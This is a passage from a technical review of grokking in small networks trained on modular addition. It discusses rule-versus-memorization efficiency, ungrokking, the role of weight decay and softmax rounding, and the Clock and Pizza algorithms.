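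### Why a one-layer transformer can still hold a mixture

Varma and colleagues take the power κ from simple layered networks, where it equals the number of layers. With ordinary weight decay, any such network with two or more layers should keep only one mechanism. Although the transformer that Nanda and colleagues describe is called one-layer, a number passes through six matrices on its way to the logits: the embedding, two in the attention layer, one on either side of the neurons, and the final matrix. If the attention proportions stayed fixed, doubling all six would multiply the logits by about 64, so κ would be about 6.

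Yet these transformers do show mixtures. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the full rule, retrained them on datasets of different sizes, and used their logit-projection measure to compare the contributions of the rule and memorization. As dataset size increased, the ratio of the rule's contribution to that of memorization rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude. They interpret this as the κ < q case, although their theory does not predict which case applies to a real network.

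The mismatch may arise because the theorem adds up the penalties as if each mechanism had its own weights. The splitting experiments of Liu and Lu suggest that a single neuron can serve both the rule and memorization, and such sharing could lower the effective κ. If two mechanisms used the same embedding, attention and neurons and differed only in one matrix, changing the balance between them would mean rescaling only that matrix. The matrix's output grows in proportion to its weights, so κ would be 1 and both mechanisms would survive, in a ratio of 4 to 1 if one were twice as efficient as the other.

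The assumption of identical training logits is also unrealistic. In the theorem, memorization covers every training example with equal strength, but a network can memorize only some of them. If it carries out the rule imperfectly, a few pairs will have small margins, and memorizing only those requires much smaller weights than memorizing everything. In the extreme case, a network that fits the wrong labels used by Doshi and colleagues must keep memorized answers whatever the value of κ. Several key frequencies also survive together, because they give high scores to different wrong answers.

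### Measuring efficiency

To test the premise about data, Varma and colleagues used their networks trained on random labels, which could only memorize, and others that relied almost entirely on the rule. They varied weight decay and dataset size, then compared networks that produced similar logits. Memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the weights needed by networks using the rule stayed the same size.

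This supports both halves of the premise, though where the two lines cross is somewhat uncertain. The rule-only networks were trained on large training sets, so their efficiency near the critical size is an extrapolation. Efficiency also varied widely between runs with different random starting weights, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others. The weights of memorizing networks covered a much wider range of sizes, and at the extremes memorization was more efficient. A single critical size for all runs is therefore a simplification.

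### Ungrokking

If memorization is more efficient below the critical size, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for p = 113 until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each of seven sizes. On small subsets, test accuracy fell close to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The transition was sharp, and networks trained on subsets of sizes in between settled at intermediate test accuracy.

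Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, but the smaller set contained only examples from the larger one, and the rule still gave the correct answer for each. The training loss alone put little pressure on the network to change. The disappearance of the rule is therefore good evidence that weight decay can favour memorization. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic tasks and on tasks that combine permutations.

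Ungrokking also shows that the critical size depends on a network's history. Networks that started with the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights reached that accuracy with about 2,000. The relative efficiency of two fixed mechanisms therefore does not determine the outcome by itself. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights and the course of training affect which mechanisms the network finds.

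### Semi-grokking

Semi-grokking could occur near the critical dataset size, where a network trained from random weights might end with both mechanisms at similar strength. Its test accuracy would then rise late, as in grokking, but stop short of 100%. This outcome is consistent with the theory of Varma and colleagues but does not follow from it, since training could also select one of the two mechanisms.

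To find examples of semi-grokking, they trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalizing fully.

In one run with 1,532 examples, 12% of all pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Then the size of the weights dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule, and that many of the other runs would also have generalized fully with more training. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that a mixture is the optimum. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, show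 that in a much simpler classification model, training near a critical point can take arbitrarily long to reach the lowest loss.

The retrained networks are better evidence for a stable mixture. They always converged to a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights on the same amount of data, so they had found better solutions, and many still contained both mechanisms.

An intermediate test accuracy such as 83% also requires the balance between rule and memorization to differ from pair to pair. The two-table simulation leaves out this variation, so the stronger table determines the answer for every held-back pair, and test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% where the efficiencies are equal.

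Other experiments near the threshold mostly ended with one mechanism or the other. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights to compute (a·b + c·d) mod 10 for single digits. When trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, four of ten runs passed 70% accuracy on held-out inputs, and with 3,000 all ten did. Few runs ended between chance and near-perfect accuracy. But the runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, which was too short to reveal plateaus like those Varma and colleagues found.

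Tian attributes the choice between mechanisms to the learning rate, the size of each training step. In this account, each neuron separately climbs towards a peak of a function that measures how well its output matches the training answers. The peaks are single frequencies when there is enough data and memorized examples when there is too little, and both kinds exist near the boundary. With p = 127 and 20% of the pairs used for training, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned the rule, while one trained at 0.005 reached higher peaks that did not generalize. Because the neurons climb separately, one network could also contain neurons of both kinds. This account is hard to reconcile with a critical size that depends only on efficiency, since the learning rate does not appear in the total loss.

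### Does stronger weight decay lower the critical size?

Changing the strength of weight decay scales the penalty on every mechanism by the same factor. In Theorem D.4, this changes the total logit but not each mechanism's share of it, so Varma and colleagues predict that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, provided there is some. Their ungrokking results are consistent with this prediction: for modular addition and most of the other tasks, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay.

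An earlier result appears to contradict this. Nanda and colleagues also trained their transformer on addition modulo 53, with the same 30% of pairs, or only 843 examples. The networks never generalized at a weight decay of 1, the value used for p = 113, but they grokked at 5. Five networks trained at the higher value reached test losses between about 4·10⁻⁶ and 3·10⁻⁴, with three or four key frequencies each. Nanda and colleagues suggest that so few pairs are easy to memorize, and that the network therefore needs stronger weight decay to learn the rule instead. The first part of this explanation fits the efficiency theory, but the second does not, because if memorization were the more efficient mechanism, stronger weight decay would not make the rule more efficient.

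The limited length of training could explain the conflict. The rule may already have been the more efficient mechanism at p = 53, but a weight decay of 1 may have been too weak to establish it before the run ended. The main experiment lasted 40,000 epochs, and the p = 53 runs otherwise used the same settings.

Several later experiments show that a slow run can easily look like a failed one. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learned modular addition and multiplication together from half of all pairs. They grokked addition after about 13,300 steps at a weight decay of 1, 45,200 at 0.2 and 98,000 at 0.1. If training had stopped at 40,000 steps, the runs at 0.2 and 0.1 would have counted as failures. Only the networks without weight decay never grokked. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar speedup in a network without attention, from 10,100 steps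 to 2,300 as weight decay rose from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.3 and above, the weights shrank almost to zero and the network learned nothing.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the size of the weights directly. They first recorded the weight norm at which a network grokked when it trained freely. In new runs, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. Networks held within 15% of that value all grokked, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. An excessive norm therefore delayed grokking, and appeared to prevent it only when the run was too short. Their two-layer network also grokked for p = 59 at a weight decay of 1 with 30% of the pairs, so at least that type of network can learn the rule at this setting even when the modulus is small.

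A rough calculation also places the p = 53 runs near the threshold. Tian derives that the number of examples needed for the rule grows in proportion to p·log p. With this scaling, the range of 1,500 to 2,050 examples in which Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking becomes about 590 to 810 for p = 53. Nanda and colleagues used 843 examples, just above that range, where 40,000 epochs could easily be too few. But the scaling is unreliable across these transformers. For p = 401 it gives about 6,700 to 9,200 examples, yet Nanda and colleagues' networks trained on 10% of the pairs, about 16,000 examples, never generalized either, though those runs may also have been too short.

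Studies that hold the training data fixed find that weight decay changes the outcome, but they don't show that it changes the optimum. In one such study, Ootani increased weight decay and saw the share of runs that grokked rise from 20% to 90%, then fall to zero. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same 368 pairs for p = 23 ended in memorization, grokking or forgetting, depending on weight decay and learning rate. In the memorizing example, weight decay shrank the weights about a tenth as fast per step as in the grokking example, so the memorizing run may again have been unfinished.

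Finite training is the most plausible explanation for the p = 53 result, but another possibility is that the mechanisms scale differently. The theorem uses the same κ for every mechanism. If the outputs of the rule and of memorization grew as different powers of their weights, their relative efficiency would depend on the size of the logits. Weight decay limits that size, so it could then change the critical dataset size. A direct test would take a p = 53 network that had grokked at a weight decay of 5 and continue training it at 1. The network should keep the rule if the rule is more efficient, and ungrok if memorization is.

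### Generalization without weight decay

The most serious objection to the efficiency account is that some networks generalize without weight decay. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that this refutes the account. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the pairs for p = 107 and saw no generalization within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. They then trained new networks on equally little data to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked for p = 113. These new networks generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their weights were growing.

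The experiment shows that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is necessary for generalization. It provides less evidence about efficiency, which depends on how large each mechanism's weights must be to produce the same logits, since a network's weights can grow during training just because its logits are growing. The imitating networks also received more information per example, because the probabilities came from a network that already followed the rule.

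Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25% of all pairs and say that generalization below it is impossible without imitation. However, in one run by Varma and colleagues, a network trained on 12% of the pairs generalized fully after 18 million epochs. This suggests that 25% is a limit for training runs of ordinary length. It also weakens the case that a failure to generalize at 20% after 30,000 iterations reflects the optimum.

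Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that training itself regularizes the network in addition to weight decay, which would explain why grokking is slower but still possible without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) proposes instead that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss merely by scaling up its logits.

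The general rule does not always have the smallest weights. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a problem in which the solution with the smallest L2 norm only memorizes, so ordinary weight decay alone does not lead to generalization. Theorem D.4 covers other norms, but it takes each mechanism's efficiency as given.

Without weight decay, very long training can undo generalization. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that lost the ability to generalize after about 10 million steps on their original training set. Ungrokking cannot explain this, because the training set had not shrunk and there was no weight decay to favour the more efficient mechanism.

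## When training stops before cleanup is finished

A network that holds both a rule and memorized answers may have settled into a lasting mixture, or weight decay may still have been removing the memorized answers when the experimenter stopped the run. A single snapshot cannot distinguish the two cases, because accuracy and ablation results may be the same in both. Training longer does not always distinguish them either, since some semi-grokking plateaus ended only after millions of epochs, so it helps to know how long cleanup should take.

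### Fitting first, shrinking later

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the order of events with a two-weight model that predicts the sum of two numbers as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits that example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 adds other numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach about (0, 2), which gives about 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then moves them slowly along that line to the point nearest zero, (1, 1).

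The total loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²), where λ is the strength of weight decay. If the weights move continuously downhill, their sum approaches its final value at the rate 4 + 2λ, and their difference shrinks at the rate 2λ. The difference changes more slowly because the training example constrains only the sum. The table gives the time each takes to cover 99% of the distance to its final value.

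| Weight decay λ | Time for the sum | Time for the difference | Final value of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 23 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 230 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the weight decay makes the second stage ten times as long, though the weights end closer to the correct values.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the same two stages occur for a broad class of training losses. At first, weak weight decay hardly matters, and the weights go where they would have gone without it, to a point where the training loss stops falling. In a large network such points usually form a continuous set, because the examples do not determine all the weights. After a time of order 1/λ, the weights start to drift noticeably along this set. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and the training loss cancels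 whatever part of the pull would spoil the fit. What remains is

dw/ds = −P(w)·w, with s = λt

Here t is training time, and P(w) keeps only the directions that leave the training loss unchanged. Since the weight decay λ appears only in the rescaled time s, the weights follow the same path for all sufficiently small values of λ, but at different speeds.

The drift can stop at a local minimum of the weight norm, so the theorem does not guarantee the smallest weights overall. A network could complete both stages and still hold some memorized answers.

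In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The true table combined three patterns, and the model could use up to ten. It fitted the known entries by about time 1, but the patterns beyond the three it needed began to fade only around time 100. By about time 10,000 it had recovered the true table. Stopping the run at time 100 would have left superfluous patterns in use, with no sign that they were temporary.

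Musat found that pressure towards smaller weights was enough to produce the rule for modular addition in a simulated two-layer network with p = 37. The second layer always fitted the training pairs exactly, so the training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, while the embeddings formed circles.

### What the theorems assume

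Both proofs treat training as continuous movement and take the limit as weight decay goes to zero. Both also require a smooth network, which excludes neurons that output zero for negative sums. Musat further assumes squared-error loss and a network that has enough weights to memorize all the examples and has already done so.

Boursier and colleagues assume that training without weight decay would settle at finite weights. Under cross-entropy, the weights would keep growing, because larger logits keep lowering the loss without ever bringing it to zero. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses cross-entropy, non-smooth neurons and the AdamW optimizer, so neither theorem covers it.

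The theorems establish that the weights shrink, but they don't guarantee better answers on unseen examples. Boursier and colleagues say only that smaller weights often go with better generalization.

### What a fixed budget leaves behind

AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate, before adding the update from the training loss. At the usual settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that receives no other update loses 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. At λ = 0.1 this takes 10,000 steps.

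Experiments outside the theorems' assumptions roughly follow the same proportion. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity. Within an intermediate range of weight decay λ, the delay between memorization and generalization was inversely proportional to λ (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate η. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives the same scaling and tests it on one-layer transformers, whose weights shrank about a quarter as fast as the formula for plain gradient descent predicts. The scaling is therefore better suited to comparing runs than to forecasting the delay in a single run. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) adds the effect of momentum, which carries a share β of each step over into the next. In Kim's linear models the delay is proportional to (1 −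 β)/(ηλ), and the delay measured in modular addition followed this formula.

Two sets of runs described earlier fit less well. Cutting weight decay tenfold delayed grokking of addition about sevenfold in the networks that also learned multiplication, and only 4.4-fold in the network without attention.

Even so, lowering λ could leave much of the cleanup unfinished in a run of fixed length. The standard transformer finished memorizing at about epoch 1,400 and finished cleanup at about epoch 14,000. If the 12,600 epochs in between scaled exactly with 1/λ, cleanup would end at about epoch 43,000 for λ = 0.3 and 127,000 for λ = 0.1. A run of 40,000 epochs would stop just before cleanup ended in the first case and less than a third of the way through it in the second. Nanda and colleagues report slower grokking at λ = 0.3 and faster grokking at λ = 3, but the average times in the same passage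 are in the opposite order, so they can't be used to test whether the time scales with 1/λ.

The activation function, like weight decay, affects the time needed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compares the standard activation function with a smooth variant called GELU. Networks of both kinds grokked at nearly the same weight norm, but those with GELU reached it 6.9 times faster.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes weight decay as a threshold for forming wave-like weights in two-layer networks, but stopping training too early could also produce what looks like a threshold. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) does not prove that the network was replacing memorized answers with a rule, because the same scaling appears in models whose internal features never change, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out.

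### How much of the rule an unfinished network contains

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looked for the rule in networks that had only just memorized their examples. The networks had 256 neurons and no attention, and trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 97 with a weight decay of 1. When training accuracy first reached 99%, accuracy on unseen pairs was below 0.01%.

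Swaroop then identified the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and the phase, or position, of that wave. An idealized network that used these values to replace the real weights with perfect waves answered 81% of the unseen pairs correctly. Phases unrelated to the rule should have given about 1%, so much of the rule's arrangement was already in the weights. But the idealization also discarded everything else in the weights and gave every neuron's waves equal strength. The result therefore shows that the components of the rule were present, but not that the original network could use them.

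Swaroop stopped the main run as soon as test accuracy passed 99.9%. At that point, 212 neurons had a clear dominant frequency, 37 clearly did not, and 7 were in between. Deleting the outputs of the last two groups, 44 neurons in total, lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Stopping at an accuracy threshold can therefore leave non-periodic neurons in the network, but only a longer run could show whether further training would have removed them.

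### Transformers without weight decay

If the delay grows as 1/λ, a network trained without weight decay should stay in the first stage forever. This is consistent with the unregularized run of Nanda and colleagues, where excluded loss never rose. That network showed no sign of a general rule, so it was not even an unfinished mixture of a rule and memorized labels. The unregularized two-layer networks of Doshi and colleagues did contain both.

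Caution is needed because Nanda and colleagues plot only one such run, and because excluded loss cannot detect structure too weak to affect the logits, such as the phases that Swaroop extracted.

Nanda and colleagues also tried L1 regularization, which pulls large and small weights towards zero with equal force, at three strengths with three runs each. None of these networks grokked. They suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Clock algorithm needs it spread over many.

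### How rounding errors stop learning

Another explanation for the failure of unregularized networks is rounding in computer arithmetic. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues trace the failure to the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In the usual 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the right answer's logit exceeds the others by more than about 16, the wrong answers no longer affect the computed sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient used to adjust the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

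Networks reach such gaps because, after memorization, the easiest way to lower cross-entropy is to scale up all the logits, which doesn't change any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that, without weight decay, updates to the output layer pointed largely in the direction that scales the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 (1 is an exact match). Weight decay pulls in the opposite direction, which they think is why it induces grokking so reliably.

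They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without regularization. On the smallest training set, 40% of the pairs, collapse began before test accuracy improved. On larger sets, test accuracy rose until collapse began, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. When they removed the right answers' gradients from a generalizing network at epoch 6,000, its learning stopped in much the same way, which is good evidence that missing gradients had also stopped learning in the earlier networks.

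Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential e^x with x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With it, networks trained on the same 40% grokked without regularization while their weight norm increased. The second remedy changes the optimizer. It subtracts from the gradient g the part that points along the current weights w:

g⊥ = g − (g·w / w·w) w

The network can then no longer lower its loss just by making its weights larger. Transformers trained this way on modular subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without the usual delay.

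StableMax is not a clean test of the rounding explanation, because it changes the loss function as well as removing the error. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, kept the loss the same and rearranged the calculation. If m is the gap between the right logit and the combined wrong ones, the right answer's gradient can take either of two equivalent forms:

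1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

For m = 20, 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 for the left side and about −2·10⁻⁹ for the right. Barron and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy rose to 61% and then dropped to 23%. With the corrected calculation, it kept rising to 85%, so rounding had reduced accuracy, but correcting it did not produce a complete rule in that run.

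Even in exact arithmetic, training slows down, because the gradient shrinks as e^(−m) as the gap m grows. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that grokking with cross-entropy, plain gradient descent and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Adam and AdamW largely avoid the slowdown by dividing each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes.

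A network can therefore stop changing without reaching a minimum of the total loss. Computing the loss in 64-bit format raises the limit from about 17 to 37, so it is a useful check. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues already used this format, so 32-bit rounding probably does not explain why their unregularized transformer failed.

### Slingshots

Rounding can also suddenly disrupt a trained network. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described long runs in which the training loss repeatedly stayed near zero, jumped, and fell again. They called this the slingshot mechanism and saw test accuracy improve at the jumps.

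Both Liu et al. and Barron et al. trace the jumps to softmax collapse. While the right answers' gradients are zero, Adam's running average of gradient sizes shrinks towards zero. Eventually the gaps of a few examples fall back below the rounding limit, and their gradients return. Adam divides these gradients by the tiny average and takes a very large step. Liu et al. measured steps about 50 times larger than the step before, which sent the loss back to the level of random guessing. When they used 64-bit format for the loss computation alone, the jumps disappeared.

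The default settings make such jumps likely. Adam adds a small constant ε to the running average to avoid dividing by zero. Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay the gap m stops growing at about ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. This is just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so in a network that uses the standard calculation, the gap reaches the limit before it stops growing.

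Whether a jump helps depends on what else controls the weights. Some networks include LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it does not change the logits. Without weight decay, a jump in such a network enlarges the weights and makes later steps relatively smaller, much like lowering the learning rate. With weight decay, the jumps only did harm. On addition modulo 31, average test accuracy was 94% with them and 100% with the corrected calculation. A single jump caused the fall from 61% to 23%, in a network with neither LayerNorm nor weight decay. Grokking does not require slingshots, since many of the one-layer transformers of Nanda and colleagues grokked without any.

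### Why some networks generalize without regularization

Under the rounding account, a network doesn't need regularization if it learns the rule before its logits grow too large. More data helps because it makes memorization harder. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues kept the task the same but made memorization harder by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input. The networks' training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization.

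The loss function also matters. Squared-error loss has a fixed target for every output, so scaling the logits up indefinitely would overshoot the targets and raise the loss. Prieto and colleagues give this as the reason shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without regularization. The main networks of Doshi and colleagues are of this type. The explanation is incomplete, however, because networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

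These shallow networks also conflict with a remark by Boursier and colleagues that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. In their account, a run without weight decay has no second stage, because nothing moves the weights once the training loss reaches its minimum. The shallow networks would therefore have to learn the rule while their training loss was still falling. This is possible because training accuracy can reach 100% well before the loss reaches zero.

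### Whether longer training always tidies

In modular addition, the mechanism that survives long training is usually the general rule. But experiments in 2023 found that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade. In-context learning means using examples in the input to answer a question, without any change to the weights.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the network to label. One of the two examples always belonged to the same class as the third character. Each of the 12,800 classes also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed in two ways:

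- It could find the matching character in the input and copy the label next to it. This is in-context learning, and it also works when the labels are new.
- It could remember which label belongs to the character and pick that label out of the two in the input. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to see which strategy determined the output. A network that copies the neighbouring label then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Copying, a form of in-context learning, dominated early. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, after which the memory-based one took over. An experimenter who stopped training at 10 million sequences would have found a mixture of the two that was only temporary.

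Both strategies used the second layer to copy a label from the input to the output, and this layer hardly changed after it had formed. When the researchers put its final weights into networks saved earlier in the run, those networks behaved almost as before. The strategies differed in the first layer. At first, its heads attended to the preceding item, which let the second layer match characters with neighbouring labels. Later, each position attended to itself. Freezing the first layer at any stage of training kept the balance between the strategies fixed from then on.

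The sharing explains why in-context learning appeared at all. In this setting, it could not develop quickly on its own and depended on the second-layer machinery that the slower, memory-based strategy was building. The two strategies helped each other early and competed later, which the paper calls coopetition. In the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, by contrast, each mechanism has its own weights and the mechanisms only compete.

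Longer training left this network with one dominant strategy, but it removed the more flexible one. A one-layer network can carry out the remaining, memory-based strategy, but the final two-layer network still needed its first layer. When the researchers removed that layer's contribution to the values that the second layer copies, accuracy on a test of the memory-based strategy fell from 98.7% to 59.3% (guessing gives 50%).

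The outcome also depended on the data. In the original task, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues made the two drawings identical, the memory-based strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted.

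## Clock and Pizza: how settings select an algorithm

A change in architecture can determine which general rule a network learns for modular addition, just as a change in the data determined which strategy survived in the in-context learning experiment. The network reaches perfect accuracy with either rule.

Zhong and colleagues showed this with two one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the proportions in which attention copies information from a and b, so the attention layer did little more than add the two embeddings. Both models otherwise had the same settings, with embeddings of 128 values, 512 neurons, and a weight decay of 2, and trained for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the 3,481 pairs.

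Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention then ran the Clock algorithm, which needs to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Constant attention can't help with that multiplication, and the second network ran the Pizza algorithm instead. (Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza network Model A and the Clock network Model B, but swap the labels once in their paper.)

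### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm also starts with a at the angle w_k·a on a circle and b at the angle w_k·b. It then takes the midpoint between them, which requires only a weighted sum. The midpoint has the coordinates

x = ½(cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)) = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b)/2)

y = ½(sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b)) = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · sin(w_k(a+b)/2)

The factor that x and y share depends on a−b and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. The remaining factors depend on a+b and set the midpoint's direction, which is half the angle of the sum. If the shared factor is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction.

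On a clock face, with p = 12 and k = 1, seven pairs add up to 8:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 o'clock | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | none | 0 |
| 12 and 8 | 10 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 11 and 9 | 10 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 o'clock | 1 |

All seven midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the Pizza algorithm its name.

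To get from the direction to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling 4 gives 8, and doubling 10 gives 20, which is also 8 on a clock face, so it does not matter on which side of the centre the midpoint lies. Absolute values do the doubling. With t for the angle w_k(a+b)/2,

|x| − |y| = |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos 2t

This relies on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the sine:

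(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · sin 2t

Since 2t is w_k(a+b), the network now has the same two coordinates that the Clock computes, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. It compares them with each candidate c in the same way as the Clock does, which gives

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

For 2 + 6, the two points are (0.5, 0.866) and (−1, 0), and their midpoint is (−0.25, 0.433). The absolute values give −0.183 for the cosine and −0.354 for the sine. That point lies at 243°, close to 8 o'clock, which is at 240°. Candidate 8 scores highest at 0.40, followed by 9 at 0.35 and 7 at 0.34.

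### How trained networks double the angle

Neurons that output zero for negative sums can easily produce absolute values. If one neuron receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|. But the version with two absolute values per coordinate is too inaccurate for larger p. It can misplace the angle by about 3.2°, which is more than half the 6.1° between neighbouring candidates when there are 59 numbers on the circle.

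Trained networks use many more terms. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the weights of a related network with two hidden layers and no attention, and found 44 neurons that process its first circle. For a midpoint at angle t, the weighted sum of their outputs was close to 8·cos(2t + 2), which is the cosine of the doubled angle with a fixed scale and phase shift. Nearly every neuron processed only one circle, so the circles hardly interfered with one another.

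Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain why so many neurons produce a clean result. They studied constant-attention transformers for p = 59 and found that each neuron has its own phase φ on the input side and almost exactly 2φ on the output side. Write [z]₊ for z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the distance factor, a neuron contributes [cos(t + φ)]₊ · cos(w_k c + 2φ) to the logit of c. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral that has an exact solution:

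∫ [cos(t + φ)]₊ · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles with which students approximate the area under a curve.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum was within 3% to 5% of the integral at all four key frequencies. They also trained 150 more networks from different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and in those 100 the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account therefore fits most of these networks, but not all.

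### Opposite numbers

The Clock algorithm gives the right answer the same score for every pair of numbers. In the Pizza algorithm, all scores shrink as the midpoint between the two numbers gets closer to the centre of the circle, and so does the margin between the right answer and the others. The margin disappears when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Once a network has averaged the points, the two pairs are identical on that circle.

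With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite. For p = 59, the worst pairs lie 29 places apart on the circle, where the factor |cos(29π/59)| ≈ 0.027 leaves the right answer with only 2.7% of the full signal. Small errors elsewhere in the network could then easily change the output. Four of the 59 possible differences between a and b leave less than 10% of the signal. Using several key frequencies reduces the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

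A network that begins by adding the two embeddings cannot avoid this factor at any single frequency. Zhong and colleagues prove that if a weighted sum of the four coordinates is unchanged when a and b are swapped, it equals cos(w_k(a−b)/2) times some function of a+b. They therefore identify the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

### How well the formulas fit

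To test the logit formula, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles (k = 17, 3 and 44) in the constant-attention network's embedding by removing everything else. Each time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

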